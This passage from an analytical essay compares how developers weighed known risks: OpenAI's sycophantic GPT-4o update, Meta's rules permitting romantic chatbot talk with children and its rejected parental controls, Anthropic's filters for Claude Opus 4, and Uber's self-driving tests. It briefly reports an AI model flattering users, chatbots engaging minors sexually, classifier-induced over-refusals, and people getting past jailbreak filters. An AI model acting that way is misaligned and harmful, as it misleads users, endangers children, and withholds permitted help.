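Reports about the original GPT-4o in 2024 describe a launch date set by leadership and a week for testing, but OpenAI's account of the later update mentions no imposed date. Commercial pressure instead affected the update through OpenAI's use of user approval as a measure of success. A company that wants people to keep using its product has a commercial reason to trust their approval, though it may also sincerely believe that people approve of what helps them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

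This account comes from OpenAI itself, and a measurement mistake is less embarrassing than a rushed launch. Still, the company had little to gain by revealing that it had overruled its testers. The quick rollback suggests that OpenAI was willing to act once the problem was obvious, and that it lacked a clear picture of the specific harm before the launch.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

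In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

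Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

These rules are hard to attribute to ignorance, because somebody at Meta had considered romantic conversations between chatbots and children, written examples, and decided what to allow. That person may have badly misjudged the harm, and senior staff may have approved a very long document without reading every example. But Meta could have written a stricter rule without new technology.

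### The court filings on parental controls

Internal messages made public in January 2026 suggest that Meta's safety staff had seen the danger much earlier. New Mexico's attorney general had obtained the messages for a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Storyboard18 reports that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic chatbots with minors' personas for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, also wanted to stop adults from creating such chatbots.

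Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed chatbots having explicit conversations with minors but rejected those controls.

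The state alleges more than the messages show, claiming that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to add reasonable protections. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents, according to The Western Journal, a conservative news site. As a party to the lawsuit, the state has good reason to pick the most damaging messages, so a fuller set might show that Zuckerberg accepted other safeguards or explained why he doubted this one.

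| Claim about Meta | What supports it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Its rules allowed romantic chats with children | Meta confirmed the document and called the passages mistaken |
| Safety staff warned about romantic chatbots in early 2024 | Named employees' messages, quoted in the state's filing |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls | Internal messages as the state presents them; Meta disputes the overall picture |
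| It broke New Mexico's consumer law 75,000 times | A jury's verdict in March 2026, about its platforms in general |
| It must restrict chatbots for minors in New Mexico | A judge's order in August 2026, which Meta said it would appeal |

The jury awarded $375 million in penalties, the most state law allowed, according to Fortune (2026). It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The verdict addresses Meta's knowledge but does not establish who decided against parental controls for chatbots, or why.

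In the second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, which will go to a mental health fund for teenagers, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. He also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, warnings, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that the order sets no deadline and covers only New Mexico. Appeals in cases of this size often take more than a year, so neither the verdict nor the order should count as final in December 2026.

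The two payments total $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), and at that rate it would earn back the payments in less than six days. Investors seemed unconcerned. One judgment of this size gives Meta little financial reason to change a popular product, but it would pay for a larger share of the harm if other states won similar judgments. The ordered restrictions could also cost it more than the payments.

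There is less evidence of commercial pressure at Meta than at Uber. A summary of a February 2024 meeting describes Zuckerberg's view as one of principle, that Meta should present the issue as one of choice and "non-censorship". The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had pushed staff to make the chatbots more engaging by loosening their limits. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. Wanting more engaging chatbots would fit Meta's business, which depends on people's attention, but the public documents don't contain a calculation of what parental controls would have cost.

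Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version. These steps suggest that the safeguards had been feasible. Meta took them after the press had exposed the problem and while the lawsuit was heading for trial.

### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, under a standard it called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required this standard for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out as it had for previous models. It applied the protections as a precaution while it continued testing.

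The evidence was suggestive. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people with access to Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those by people with only the internet. A better written plan is still far from a working weapon, and Anthropic could have cited that as a reason to wait for proof.

Instead it added filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material, mainly about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report ways around the filters. To make the model harder to steal, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve some kinds of access.

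*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports tests of an earlier version of these filters on a different Claude model. The filters reduced the success rate of artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. For a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals a day. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of a demonstration of such filters.

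Anthropic faced ordinary competitive pressure from OpenAI and Google. It accepted a continuing cost under that pressure, but there is no sign that it had to give up a launch. It had written its policy in 2023 and developed the filters before it needed them, so most of the work was done by the time the test results came in. The case is therefore good evidence that a company will pay for a safeguard, but weak evidence that it would stop selling a model that lacked one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its broader commitment to pause but kept these protections.

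Anthropic also narrowed the standard about a week before it had to meet it at launch. Under the changed policy, security no longer had to withstand theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change. The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the requirement where it was hardest to meet, although a company may reasonably decide that it can't yet stop determined insiders.

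Nearly everything known about the decision comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking careful. No outside agency has examined its internal messages as the NTSB examined Uber's data. Messages from staff who wanted weaker or stronger filters could change this account considerably.

### Ignorance, ability or motive

| Case | What the developers knew | Safeguard within reach | Documented pressure | What they did first |
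|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Operators used phones, and people crossed away from crosswalks | A second operator | More test cars and miles, planned launch | Removed the second operator |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Sycophancy was a risk, and the update felt slightly off | A test for sycophancy, or a delay | Favourable reactions from users | Launched, then withdrew the update within days |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Safety staff had warned about romantic and sexual chats | Stricter rules and parental controls | Reported push for engagement, which Meta disputes | Gave minors access without the controls |
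| Anthropic, 2025 | It could not rule out help with biological weapons | Filters and tighter security | Competition, extra computing costs | Launched with both |

Uber mainly lacked motive, at least to keep the second operator. The company had the people and the procedure, and gave them up to test more cars. Ability also mattered for the braking, because the two systems conflicted. Uber had also only partly understood the danger of leaving one person to watch a machine that usually works.

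At OpenAI, the problem was closer to a lack of awareness. Staff knew that sycophancy existed but not that this update had made it much worse. They would have found out by testing for it, so their ignorance resulted partly from an earlier decision about what to measure.

If the state's account is right, Meta's child-safety specialists recognised the harm, and the company could have built parental controls, which are an ordinary software feature. But the specialists, like many of the practitioners in the interview studies, lacked the authority to insist on them.

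Anthropic acted on the weakest evidence of harm of the four developers. Nobody had used Opus 4 to make a weapon, and its testers could not say whether anybody could. Uber, by contrast, had caught 18 operators using their phones. In these cases, the strength of the safeguards did not match how strong the developers' evidence was.

A more plausible explanation is that the two companies placed the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection unless staff could show that the model was below the danger threshold, so the safeguard applied when they were uncertain. OpenAI's process let the update go ahead unless someone could show a serious problem, and a vague feeling wasn't enough. The practitioners Ali and colleagues interviewed had faced the same demand for proof. Anthropic wrote its rule long before it had a particular launch to protect, when the rule was easy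 to agree to.

The four cases fit that explanation but are too few to establish it. Anthropic also differs from the others in its staff, its customers and its reputation for caution. Its filters affected only a narrow set of requests, whereas removing a second operator changed the cost of every mile that Uber drove. Uber might not have kept a rule that reversed the burden of proof, because following it would have halved the miles each pair of drivers could log.

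### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that it had ended in a particular way, then asked everyone how likely each possible outcome had seemed from the facts alone. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when it was false.

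Anyone who reads Miller's email today knows that a car killed somebody five days later, but his managers did not know that would happen when they received it. More than 1,000 people worked in Uber's self-driving unit. If 1% of them had complained in writing about a hazard, the managers would have had at least ten such messages to judge. After any accident at a company that size, investigators have a good chance of finding an employee who predicted it.

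Uber's managers could also have cited their cars' roughly 50,000 trips on the Tempe route without a death, though even without hindsight those trips were weak evidence of safety. If each trip covered the full 11.2 miles, the cars had driven about 560,000 miles there. A car that kills someone once every 187,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Ordinary American traffic kills roughly one person every 85 million miles, so Uber's record could not show that its cars were anywhere near as safe as human drivers.

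The best way to avoid hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote and did before the harm occurred. Sinha's message came 19 months before Reuters published Meta's rules. Anthropic set its threshold before it had a model that might cross it. Competitors' practices at the time are also useful evidence, because if others kept a safeguard, its value must have been clear before the harm.

### Selection

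Failures also attract far more investigation than successes. The NTSB examined Uber's car because someone had died. If a second operator had braked in time, the event would have been recorded in an incident log, and nobody outside the company would have learned that the safeguard worked. Reporters and courts choose cases in much the same way, so the public record overrepresents warnings that companies ignored.

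This can make warnings look more accurate than they are. Suppose OpenAI's testers have vague doubts about ten of 50 updates, and two of those ten turn out badly while the other 48 updates are harmless. Someone who studies only the two failures will find that the testers were right each time, though they were right about only two of the ten updates they doubted. A company that always listened to them would have delayed eight harmless updates. That might still be worthwhile if the two failures were serious, but someone who looks only at the failures can't tell how many harmless updates would be delayed.

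The successes that become public are also a selected group. Anthropic published its decision about Opus 4 because it reflects well on the company. Nobody hears about the product team that noticed a fault and fixed it the next day, or the company that left out a safeguard and had no incident as a result. A fair sample would have to select launches before anyone knew how they would turn out, and record every safeguard that staff proposed.

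Selection bias is a serious problem for any estimate of how often developers ignore what they know. It matters much less for whether awareness of a risk is enough to make developers build safeguards, because one well-documented exception shows that it isn't. The strongest exception here is Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test vehicles.
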